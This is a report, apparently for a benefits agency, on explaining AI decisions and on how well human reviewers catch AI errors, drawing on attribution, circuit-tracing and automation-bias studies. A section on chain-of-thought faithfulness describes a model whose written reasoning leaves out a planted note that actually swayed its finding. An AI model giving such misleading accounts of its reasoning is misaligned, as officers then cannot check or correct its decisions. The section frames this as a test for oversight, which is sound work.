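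Kaur and colleagues built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the recorded age to 38 for a tenth of the high earners, which made predicted income jump at that age. Four of the eleven participants noticed. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, although they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant said about the spike at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

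Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 data scientists to test whether people would notice a nonsensical explanation. They showed some participants charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared at the top. These participants had less confidence in the model, but few people in any group voiced suspicions, and about two-thirds of all participants rated the model favourably for deployment. GAM users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users did.

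The setting was artificial, since most of the eleven barely knew the dataset and the people in the survey could not explore it. Someone who had worked with the records for years might have doubted the spike at once, which is a reason to have domain experts as well as data scientists read these charts. Kaur and colleagues also found that more experienced data scientists were less likely to accept the nonsensical charts.

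Part of the difficulty is that people ask questions the tool can't answer. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) suggests that data scientists may want to know whether a processing error has corrupted an input, or whether the model relies on an accident of its training data. A list of credits doesn't show either. A large credit for age 38 could reflect a real pattern, a data error or a coincidence, and somebody has to check the records to find out which.

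### When two tools disagree

Other attribution tools calculate different quantities. LIME makes many small changes to a case, records the model's response to each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly. On the two-input network at A = B = 1, the gradient is 60 for A and 40 for B, and the Shapley credits are 40 and 20. Both sets of numbers are correct because the gradient measures the effect of a small change in each input, while the credits divide the 60 points that the inputs have already added.

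When a model has many inputs, explanation tools may also differ on which ones matter. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies, 21 of whom had often met conflicting explanations. The interviewees worried when tools listed different top inputs, ranked them differently, or differed on whether an input had raised or lowered the output. They seldom worried about differences in the raw numbers, which 24 of them thought could not be compared across tools.

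Krishna and colleagues used these complaints to devise measures of disagreement between explanation tools. One measure, feature agreement, is the share of the top k inputs that two tools have in common, so tools that share three of their top five inputs score 0.6. The researchers compared six explanation methods across four datasets and found frequent disagreement for many kinds of model. They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

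Things don't seem to have improved much since. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods. Of these, 70.6 per cent had used feature attribution, across 16 techniques. More respondents had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or popular than because rigorous research supported it, and 44.1 per cent said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. About three-quarters still found the methods at least moderately helpful. The survey is small and probably attracted people who like these tools, so it is better evidence of users' confusion than of the tools' usefulness.

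An agency could avoid some of the trouble by choosing one explanation method before it sees any results and writing down why. Otherwise an officer or provider can try several tools and keep the chart that makes the decision look most reasonable.

### What credits cannot settle

Some of these limits would remain even if every user understood the tool perfectly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Bilodeau and colleagues, proves that for model classes as rich as neural networks, methods that are complete and linear can do no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves. A method is complete if its credits sum to the gap between output and baseline, and linear if the credits for a sum of two models are the sums of the credits for each. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients on the way from the baseline to the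 case.

For example, suppose two models score claimants using only their undeclared income. Both give a score of 50 to a claimant with 1,000 a month and 10 to a claimant with none, so the credit for income is 40 in both. The first model adds 0.04 points for every unit of income. The second adds 0.08 points per unit up to an income of 750, where the score reaches 70, and then subtracts 0.08 for each further unit. If the claimant proves that 100 of the 1,000 was a gift, her score falls to 46 on the first model and rises to 58 on the second. If the agency flags claims at 50 or above, the first model no longer flags her but the second still does, and nobody could have predicted this difference from the credit of 40.

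The theorem needs inputs that can take many values, because the model's output must be able to curve between the baseline and the claim. It therefore doesn't strictly cover the yes/no network, though the checklist shows a similar failure there. The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone who can run the model from setting income to 900 and looking at the new score. Once the officer has a specific question, a few reruns may help her more than any chart.

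Günther and colleagues ask how much an explanation adds to what the reader already knew. They start with all the models that would give this claim the same score, then keep only those that would also give the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original set, measured by how easily models in the set can fit random noise. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees in general, and counterfactual explanations ("you would have scored 46 if your income had been 900") are uninformative about smooth functions in general. SHAP becomes informative if the reader knows that the tree is shallow, and counterfactuals become informative if she knows a limit on how fast the score can change.

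Günther and colleagues conclude that trying to explain arbitrarily complex models one case at a time is "doomed to fail". That may be too strong for an officer who doesn't need to reconstruct the model and may only want to know which of 300 fields to check first. Even a crude list of credits could help her if it usually points to the right fields, which the agency would have to test. The result is a much bigger problem for an auditor who wants to infer from many individual explanations that the network treats claimants consistently.

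Other researchers have looked for conditions under which attribution works. *InstaSHAP* (2025) proposes a test that the agency could run in an afternoon. The agency would train a GAM on the same data and trust SHAP only if the GAM matches the network's accuracy or can reproduce its predictions. Reproducing the predictions seems the safer criterion, since two models can be equally accurate but make mistakes on different people. If the GAM passes, however, the agency could use that readable model instead of the network, as Rudin recommends.

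Correlated inputs need separate treatment. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that credits for single inputs can fail even on very simple functions if one group of inputs is correlated, and that credits for whole groups can succeed. An agency with income figures from the tax office, the bank and the claimant could therefore report one credit for "income". *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows a limit on ranking correlated inputs. Suppose one version of the network relies more on the tax figure and another, equally accurate, relies more on the bank figure. No ranking can be faithful (match each version), stable (stay the same across both) and complete (put one input above the other). One solution is to give up completeness and report a tie, which is less satisfying to read but doesn't reverse when the provider retrains the network.

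Consistent with these findings, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says that explanation tools for opaque models are often imperfect approximations and that relying on them too heavily may mislead. It advises organisations that process social or demographic data to prefer an interpretable model.

### Tracing a language model's calculations

Crediting individual inputs is of little use for the agency's AI agent, because its language model reads whole letters and writes whole findings. An analyst might instead look inside the model. Circuit tracing, a method proposed by the AI company Anthropic, produces a graph of the calculations behind a particular output. Suppose the model has read a claim file and written "The claimant was", and is about to write "overpaid". To find out why, the analyst would take these steps.

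1. **Fix the text.** The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The graph will concern this text and this prediction.
2. **Swap in readable parts.** Inside each layer of the model, an attention step moves information between tokens, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron processes each token. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes training a transcoder, a component that imitates what the small network does to its inputs but uses a large number of features, few of them active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will respond to one recognisable thing, such as a mention of wages. *WASD* (2026) calls the result a replacement model.
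3. **Make the replacement match.** The transcoders imitate imperfectly, so researchers add error terms that carry whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce, as *DifFRACT* (2026) does for a model that generates images. They also freeze attention at the values it had on this text. Effects between features then become simple multiplications and additions.
4. **Calculate the links.** The strength of the link from a source s to a target t is A = a × w, where a is how active the source is and w is the weight of the connection. A feature with activity 2 and weight 1.5 contributes 3.
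5. **Prune.** The software removes links too weak to matter, since the full graph is far too big to read.
6. **Interpret what is left.** People look at what each feature responds to, put similar features into groups, name the groups, and work out a circuit from them.

Suppose the graph shows a total push of 5 towards "overpaid", with 3 from features about undeclared income, 0.8 from features about tax records, and 1.2 from error terms. The error terms represent calculations that the replacement model doesn't capture, and they make up 24 per cent of the push. An analyst who looked only at the labelled features would see an explanation based on income and tax, and would not know that about a quarter of the explanation was missing.

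*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) notes another gap: the graphs hold attention fixed, so they don't explain why the model attended to some parts of its input more than others. If the agent relied on last year's tax letter when this year's was also in the file, the graph may show the effect of last year's letter without showing why the model used it, and that reason may be what the agency most needs to know.

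The work also takes a lot of expert time. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* still uses human experts to get from the pruned graph to the final circuit. A model chooses at least 200 tokens to write a 200-word finding, and each choice would need its own graph. If an analyst needed two hours per graph and studied only the five most important words, she would spend ten hours on one claim. That could be worthwhile for a fault that affects thousands of claimants, but no agency could review its ordinary caseload this way.

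*WASD* suggests that it may be possible to analyse a model's overall behaviour by examining a small fraction of its neurons. But each graph covers only one text, so an analyst would have to compare many graphs before drawing such a general conclusion. Adolfi and colleagues' results on circuits also suggest that a circuit that explains one case may not explain the next. The analyst can at least test the circuit she has by turning down the "undeclared income" features in the original model. If the model still writes "overpaid", the graph was misleading.

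### Letting other models do the interpreting

Researchers have begun to automate the slowest step, working out what the features mean. *ADAG* (2026) describes a pipeline that traces a circuit, records what affects each feature and what it affects, groups features with similar profiles, and writes a plain-language description of each group. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* also groups features automatically, to make labelling them less work.

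In a common design, a language model reads passages that strongly activate a feature and proposes a label for it. Another model uses the label to predict where the feature will be active in new passages, and researchers score the label by comparing those predictions with the feature's actual activity. A good score shows that the label fits those passages. But if they all came from news articles, a feature labelled "undeclared income" might still respond to any payment mentioned late in a document, including payments that the agency must ignore under benefits law.

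Wrong labels add up across a graph, as wrong steps do in the agent's work. If one model writes all the labels, a single misunderstanding could also affect labels throughout the graph and make it look more coherent.

Automation therefore changes the expertise the agency needs. It no longer needs someone to read thousands of activating passages, but it does need someone who can tell when a label is wrong. The best person to write the test documents may be the benefits lawyer, who knows which payments look suspicious but are lawful. An engineer must then run those documents through the model and read the activations. If the agency buys the tool and treats its descriptions as findings, nobody does this checking. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of studying models' internals, and fluent descriptions seem likely to increase that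 risk.

### Reading the model's own reasoning

Language models can also write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Anyone who knows the language can read it without understanding baselines or transcoders, so an officer will naturally treat it as a record of why the agent suspended a payment.

A model's written reasoning may not be an accurate record of how it reached its answer. The same hidden calculations produce both the reasoning and the answer, and they can use information that never appears in the text. Models learn to write reasoning from human writing and from training that mostly rewards correct or convincing answers, neither of which ensures that the text matches what happened inside the model. Reasoning that the model writes before its answer can influence the answer, because the model rereads its own words as it continues. But a justification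 that the agent writes after choosing suspension can't have influenced that choice.

Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it reflects what drove the answer. The agency could test this by planting something. Suppose it takes 100 claims, adds a note to each file that a former officer found the claimant "difficult", and compares the agent's findings with and without the note. In 30 claims the finding changes to overpayment, and in 12 of those the written reasoning mentions the note. On this test the reasoning is faithful in 40 per cent of the affected cases. In the other 18, the officer would read a respectable argument about tax records and never learn that a colleague's remark had tipped the decision. (The agent's findings vary from run to run anyway, so the agency would have to run each claim several times to know which changes the note caused.)

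Monitorability, a related property, is whether someone who reads the reasoning can detect the behaviour she is worried about, even if the reasoning is incomplete. In some of the 18 cases the agent may have skipped over a payslip that clearly cleared the claimant, and an alert officer would notice the gap without knowing about the note. If she caught 8 of the 18, she would have detected 20 of the 30 bad findings. This figure depends on the officer as well as the model, and a high one is only useful if she doesn't also flag many sound findings. Both measurements apply to one version of the model and one kind of influence, so the agency would have to repeat them after each update, and a test with planted notes wouldn't show whether the agent reacts to a claimant's surname.

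Some researchers are trying to check a model's written reasoning against its internals. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) applies circuit tracing to selected parts of the reasoning and builds a small graph for each sentence, to look for mismatches between the sentence and the internal calculation. A mismatch doesn't prove that the sentence is unfaithful, because the graph is an approximation with error terms and frozen attention.

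Even unfaithful reasoning can be useful to an officer if she treats it as a list of claims to verify. If the agent writes that the claimant earned 840 in March but the payslip shows 340, she can reject the finding whether or not that figure influenced the model's decision. If every stated fact is true, something unstated may still have decided the case, so she also has to check whether those facts are enough, under the rules, to justify stopping the payment.

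### What each tool demands of its reader

| Tool | What the reader has to know | A check that does not rely on the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley credits | The baseline, how the tool fills in missing inputs, and whether inputs interact | Change the input and run the model again |
| Gradients and LIME | How small the changes were, and whether such a claim could exist | Run the model on real claims that differ in one fact |
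| Circuit graph | What a transcoder is, how large the error terms are, and what frozen attention leaves out | Alter the feature in the original model and see whether the output changes |
| Automated labels | Which passages the labelling model saw, and which lawful cases resemble the suspicious ones | Write new documents and see whether the feature responds as the label predicts |
| Written reasoning | The rules of the benefit, and whether the model wrote the text before or after it chose | Compare the stated facts with the records, and rerun the case without the suspected influence |

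## Do experts interpret AI results better than other users?

Readers need some knowledge to use each of these tools, so the agency might expect a benefits lawyer or a trained analyst to interpret a result better than a new recruit. Researchers have tested versions of that idea on doctors, AI students and members of the public. The agency needs readers who reject more of the wrong results without also rejecting more of the right ones.

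### When people can see the formula

Designers often assume that people will use a model better if it is simple and they can see how it works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 internet users. Participants estimated what New York apartments had sold for, with help from a model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions. The experiments varied only whether the model used two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and whether participants saw the whole formula or just the prediction.

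For each apartment in the first experiment, a participant guessed what the model would predict, saw the actual prediction, and then gave her own estimate of the price. If the model predicted m, she guessed g, and her own estimate was u, then:

- simulation error = |m − g|, which is small if she can tell what the model will do
- deviation = |m − u|, which is small if she follows the model

A small deviation from the model's prediction is good only when the model is right. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the people using it, so they would have done best to copy its prices. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high.

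People who saw a model's two-input formula were the best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used an eight-input model with hidden workings. On an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who did not. The formula adds $350,000 per bathroom, or $1,050,000 for the three, so people who saw it could have noticed the problem.

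A second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results. In the third, participants estimated the price of every apartment before they saw the model, and those who saw a formula were no longer worse at correcting the model's errors. In the fourth, some participants saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message improved their estimates and removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment's unusual features. That fits the evidence, though the third experiment differed from the first in several ways, and participants may also have stuck too closely to the estimates they had already entered.

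The formula was useful to the researchers, however. They read it, noticed that it would overvalue bathrooms, and used that to design the odd apartments. They had time to look for failures, and a short warning was then enough to help people who didn't. The agency could divide the work in the same way. An analyst who knows that the checklist adds 40 points for small payments that the law ignores could put a warning on those claims, so that officers don't have to find the problem in the formula themselves.

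All this comes from laypeople and one simple model, and people who know the subject may behave differently.

### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 27 radiologists of differing experience. Each rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast images, after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggested ratings were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

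*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with AI markings and once without. For scans on which the AI raised a false alarm, the figures below show how often readers still rated the scan as unremarkable.

| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right | Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong | Scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Scans rated unremarkable, AI false alarm |
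|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Radiologists read mammograms about equally well at all levels of experience when the AI's suggestion was right, but the more experienced ones did much better when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists got an average of two or three of the 12 cases with a wrong suggestion right, while very experienced radiologists got five or six. Even the very experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong on average.

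These percentages don't carry over directly to hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the system was simulated and that the ten correct suggestions at the start served to establish its credibility. Every mammogram also came with a suggestion, so the study doesn't show how many of the 12 the same radiologists would have got right unaided.

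The most experienced readers were not swayed at all on the brain scans. One possible reason is that the software marked a particular spot, where a specialist can recognise a harmless variation in the artery. A BI-RADS rating sums up a whole image, which gives a specialist less to check. But the table's brain-scan figures rest on only 30 readings at each level of experience, so the difference between the two studies may also be due to chance.

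When an AI system misses a finding, it does not direct the reader's attention to it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, from a radiology news site, reports that readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71 per cent, but fell to 39 per cent when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. The readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. The agency's officers are in a similar position when a claim containing a large overpayment scores 10, because nothing on the screen prompts them to open it.

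Even an expert who reads the evidence correctly may act on wrong advice from an AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a breast-imaging simulation in which residents (doctors in specialist training) saw risk estimates from a language model. It analysed their image ratings separately from their recommendations for the patient. When the AI was wrong, residents who had rated the image correctly changed their recommendation to follow the AI in 19.4 per cent of cases. The reverse, a wrong rating with the right recommendation, occurred in 4.3 per cent of evaluations. A benefits officer might likewise decide that the evidence of income is weak and still let the suspension stand because the agent recommended it.

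### Explanations for people who know the subject

Explanations ought to help experts most, since an expert can see when a reason makes no medical sense. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised trial that tested this idea. In it, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure, some with help from an AI model. Some predictions came from a normal model and some from a deliberately biased one. Half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations, which marked what the model had relied on.

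| What clinicians saw | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points |
| Normal model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, explanations recovered about 2 points of the lost accuracy, which could be due to chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a moderate benefit is still possible. Yet the explanations showed that the biased model relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians presumably knew that weak bones don't cause pneumonia. They may not have known how to read the explanations, or they may not have looked at them closely, but the trial's results don't show which.

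Explanations did not significantly improve neurosurgeons' accuracy in a study that *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with its predictions, then with both the predictions and a map of the pixels that most influenced the model. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the predictions, and the further rise to 88.5 per cent with the maps was not statistically significant. Because the conditions came one after another, practice could account for some of the gain, including the gain from the predictions. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7 per cent, as having a low risk of bias.

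Some evidence is more favourable. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* studied people without medical training who read radiology reports. When both the person and the AI had got a task wrong, people switched to the correct answer after seeing the explanation for the AI's wrong prediction. The suggested reason is that explanations make people reconsider their own judgment as well as the AI's. That could help an officer too, but only if the explanation prompts her to go back to the claim file.

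Experts and laypeople may also use the same explanation for different purposes. In *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* (2024), non-specialists relied on explanations alone to understand the model's output, and mostly found them insufficient. Experts compared the explanations with what they already knew and criticised the model where it didn't match real life. This is good evidence that domain expertise gives people an independent basis for checking an output, but it doesn't show how often the experts' criticisms were right.

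Differences among laypeople seem to matter less. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) asked people to check a toxic-comment classifier and compared them by age, gender, previous experience and personality. It concluded that lay users may be more alike than different, and that designers should concentrate on larger differences between groups. An agency with a small design budget might therefore make one version of its screens for officers and another for claimants, without adapting either to personality.

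There is less evidence on how explanations affect doctors who use language models. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* notes that earlier studies mostly measured whether the model's diagnosis was correct and neglected how its explanation influenced the doctor. A written explanation may be easier to check than a coloured map, since a doctor can compare each stated symptom with the patient's notes, but its fluency may also make it more persuasive when it is wrong.

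### What AI students saw in meaningless numbers

An agency that finds its officers are reading explanations badly might send them on an AI course. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in XAI*, compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 people who had no background in programming or AI. Both groups watched videos of three robots fetching supplies across a field of boulders and a river of lava. The robots took identical actions and differed only in how they explained themselves:

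- One gave reasons in ordinary language, such as needing to wait for a gap between the boulders.
- One only announced its action ("I will stand still").
- One displayed numbers that estimated the value of each possible action, without saying what the numbers were or which action each belonged to.

One robot showed the numbers its software used to choose actions, with the highest value determining its choice. The numbers had no labels, so nobody could have used them to understand a particular move. The AI students still ranked this robot as more intelligent than the one that announced its actions. People without an AI background showed no clear preference between the robots on intelligence, but had more confidence in the robot that announced its actions than in the one with the numbers.

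The numbers given by one robot, NR, impressed some people both with and without AI training, for different reasons. Lahaye's (2024) lecture slides, *Explainable AI*, quote a participant without AI training: "Because I could not understand [NR's] output, I deemed it to be intelligent." An AI student couldn't follow the numbers either but took them as a sign that the robot was calculating something. Others in the AI group thought they could do more with numbers if the robot failed.

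Ehsan and colleagues showed that some AI training can give people reasons to trust figures they can't interpret, which is a risk for an agency that puts Shapley credits on every officer's screen. They didn't show that AI training makes people worse at catching mistakes, because the experiment measured opinions about robots and didn't ask participants to find an error. The people in the AI group were students, and Kaur and colleagues found that more experienced data scientists were less likely to accept nonsensical charts.

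The course also gave the students no system expertise, such as knowing that a particular robot misjudges fast boulders. To find out whether such knowledge helps, researchers would have to give it to some people and not to others.

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a study of chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even though they had heard that the system was unreliable. A doctor can't tell from such a general warning which patients' results to doubt. The apartment message in the experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues was attached to the case that the model got wrong, and it worked. The participants and tasks were very different, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it favours warnings about specific claims over a line in the manual saying that the network makes mistakes.

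### When a person improves on the system

An expert can catch many errors and still make the overall results worse. Let p be the share of cases that the system gets right, c the share of its errors that the person corrects, and w the share of its right answers that she wrongly overturns. Then

combined accuracy = p(1 − w) + (1 − p)c

and the person improves on the system only if (1 − p)c > pw, or equivalently if

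c / w > p / (1 − p)

Suppose an officer corrects 40 per cent of the network's errors and wrongly overturns 5 per cent of its right answers, which makes her eight times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. If the network gets 730 claims in 1,000 right, she corrects 108 errors and adds about 37, and accuracy rises to roughly 80 per cent. If it gets 900 right, she corrects 40 errors and adds 45, and accuracy falls slightly, to 89.5 per cent. If it gets 990 right, she would have to be 99 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one to keep accuracy from falling.

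(The formula counts all errors as equal. The agency might reasonably accept 45 missed overpayments to prevent 40 wrongful suspensions.)

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average performances divided by the standard deviation. Positive values mean the combination did better.

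| Comparison | g |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against whichever did better alone | −0.23 |
| Against the better one, where people beat the AI | +0.46 |
| Against the better one, where the AI beat people | −0.54 |
| Against the better one, on decisions | −0.27 |
| Against the better one, on creating content | +0.19 |

The last figure is not clearly different from zero, but the gap between decision tasks and content-creation tasks is statistically significant. Using the better performer as the baseline also biases the comparison slightly against the combination, because luck affects which one does better in a given experiment.

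Cabrera and others used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was equally accurate on each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every 100 pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task overall are also better at deciding when to trust themselves.

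That is the best support for hiring experts, and it means their value depends on how well they judge this kind of claim compared with the network. An improvement in the network can therefore turn a helpful officer into a harmful one. The experiments date from mid-2023 or earlier, and AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so people probably beat the AI on fewer of these tasks now.

Neither explanations nor the type of participant made a significant difference in the pooled data. This doesn't show that expertise is useless, because the comparison wasn't controlled. Some experiments recruited doctors and others recruited students or online workers, usually for different tasks with different systems. Results also varied far more between experiments than sampling error would produce. Separate experiments on readers of differing experience, such as the mammography study, are better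 evidence on whether expertise helps.

In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Dividing the task in advance might work better. For example, the agent could fetch and sort records and the officer could judge what they mean. Only three of the experiments tried something like this, and their average result was positive (g = 0.22) but far too uncertain to rely on.

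### How much does training change?

The meta-analysis covers 74 papers, and *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reexamined all of them to see whether participants had a chance to learn. Most studies had overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling them the right answer afterwards. People and AI together performed somewhat better in studies with this outcome feedback. They tended to outperform both people alone and AI alone when people got explanations and feedback, but to do worse than the better of the two when people got explanations without feedback.

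One plausible reading is that people learn from feedback which explanations go with wrong answers. An officer who sees "undeclared income +40" on ten claims and later learns that seven were sound can see that this explanation is often misleading, which the chart doesn't show. But the studies with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways, and the reanalysis calls for experiments that vary the learning opportunities directly.

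The choice of practice cases probably matters as much as practice itself. The radiologists in the mammography study started with ten cases in which the AI was always right, which can only have taught them to trust it. Participants in the first apartment experiment saw the true price after each of ten practice apartments, but all ten were ordinary, so they couldn't learn that the model overpriced apartments with too many bathrooms. Practice cases for the agency's officers should therefore include the network's known failures, mixed with sound results so that officers don't learn to reject everything.

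In the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch suggests that designers show the probability of each output, teach users how the system reasons, and make sure users feel accountable for their own decisions. He didn't test any of these suggestions in the mammography study.

Much of what people say about system expertise is also untested. Gaube and colleagues propose dividing oversight between developers and domain experts, but write that researchers don't yet understand the conditions that make it effective. The experiments have measured how years of experience in a domain affect readers who get wrong advice. The message about bathrooms is the closest thing to a test of whether it helps to know how a particular system fails.

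The agency could measure it on its own officers without much expense. It would have the network score old claims for which the right answer is now known. It would then randomly assign half the officers to an afternoon of training on the network's typical failures and the other half to an afternoon on benefits law. Every officer would then judge the same mixture of right and wrong results, which would give the agency c and w for both groups. If training raised the share of errors corrected from 40 to 60 per cent, the agency would need about 94 judgements of wrong results per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With 12 wrong results per officer, that would take eight officers in each group, or somewhat more because one officer's answers tend to be similar.

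Officers may check more carefully when they know they are taking part in a test. A second round a few months later, with the old claims mixed unannounced into their normal caseload, would give a more realistic figure.

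## What does heavy automation do to a reviewer's understanding?

Officers might do worse in that second round because the network or the agent will have done part of their job for months by then, and people lose some of their skill at work that a machine does for them.

### The work that remains

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) examined this problem in *Ironies of Automation*, using industrial plants and some examples from aircraft. She notes that designers may see human operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but still leave them the tasks that the designers can't work out how to automate, usually watching the system and taking over when it fails.

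Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced plant operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes the process swing around the target. An experienced operator who now only monitors may have become a beginner again. Such operators take over only when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

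Knowledge also fades when people seldom use it. An officer who calculates awards from payslips applies the rule about small payments every week. Once she only approves the agent's findings, she may not think of that rule for a year. Bainbridge argues that people understand and remember this kind of knowledge only if they practise it and see the results, so a refresher course may not help much. Bainbridge also reports a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. The agency would face this problem when its older officers retired.

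Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Automatic alarms can replace continuous watching, but then somebody has to notice when one breaks. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

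The operator also has no good standard to check against. A company may install a system because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask him to judge whether its decisions are acceptable. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task.

Bainbridge argues from scattered studies, and many of her examples concern people who must react within seconds or minutes. A benefits officer can spend an hour on a claim, and she accepts that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. But having more time doesn't reduce the effect of forgetting a rule.

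### Losing track and trusting too much

A reviewer can keep all her skill and still be unable to take over a case because she doesn't know what has happened in it. Bainbridge describes plant operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Gaube and colleagues write that a person can safely take over from a failing AI system only with enough situational awareness, meaning a grasp of what is going on at that moment. Researchers call the loss of this awareness the out-of-the-loop problem.

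Early evidence was mixed. In one study that Bainbridge cites, pilots reported planning less deeply with the autopilot on when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot left them free to think. The effect may therefore depend on which work the machine takes over. An agent that only fetches records could give an officer more time to think about the claimant, while one that also writes the finding gives her less reason to do so.

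Automation bias is a different problem, because it can mislead a reviewer who has all the evidence. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides it into errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice despite contrary evidence, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system did not prompt them. An officer makes an error of commission by approving a suspension when the payslip clears the claimant, and an error of omission by leaving an overpaid claim unopened because the system gave it a low score.

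The bias also appears outside offices and hospitals. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30 per cent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people are also more likely to defer to an AI output when it is harder to check, which is a problem for systems as complex as the agency's agent.

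### Physicians with a failing AI

Studies have not yet established whether a reviewer would notice if a system that used to work well began to fail. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90 per cent to 60, then 50, and finally 0. In the last block, they also mismatched the audio and visual cues.

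The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to about 58 per cent. Only six of them (12.5 per cent) volunteered that the system had got worse, and 18 (37.5 per cent) said so when the researchers asked directly.

The physicians did not always follow the AI. If they were right 81 per cent of the time when it was right 90 per cent of the time, they must have rejected at least a tenth of its correct answers, even if they corrected none of its mistakes (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81). In the last block the AI was always wrong, and the physicians still answered correctly in about 58 per cent of cases. They rejected some good advice and accepted a lot of bad advice, so making them more suspicious in general would not have solved the problem.

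Neely notes that the study tested one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, that 38 per cent of participants were still in training, and that the AI failed far more abruptly than most systems do. Without a figure for physicians working alone, it is also hard to separate the part of the fall caused by trusting the AI from the part caused by the mismatched cues.

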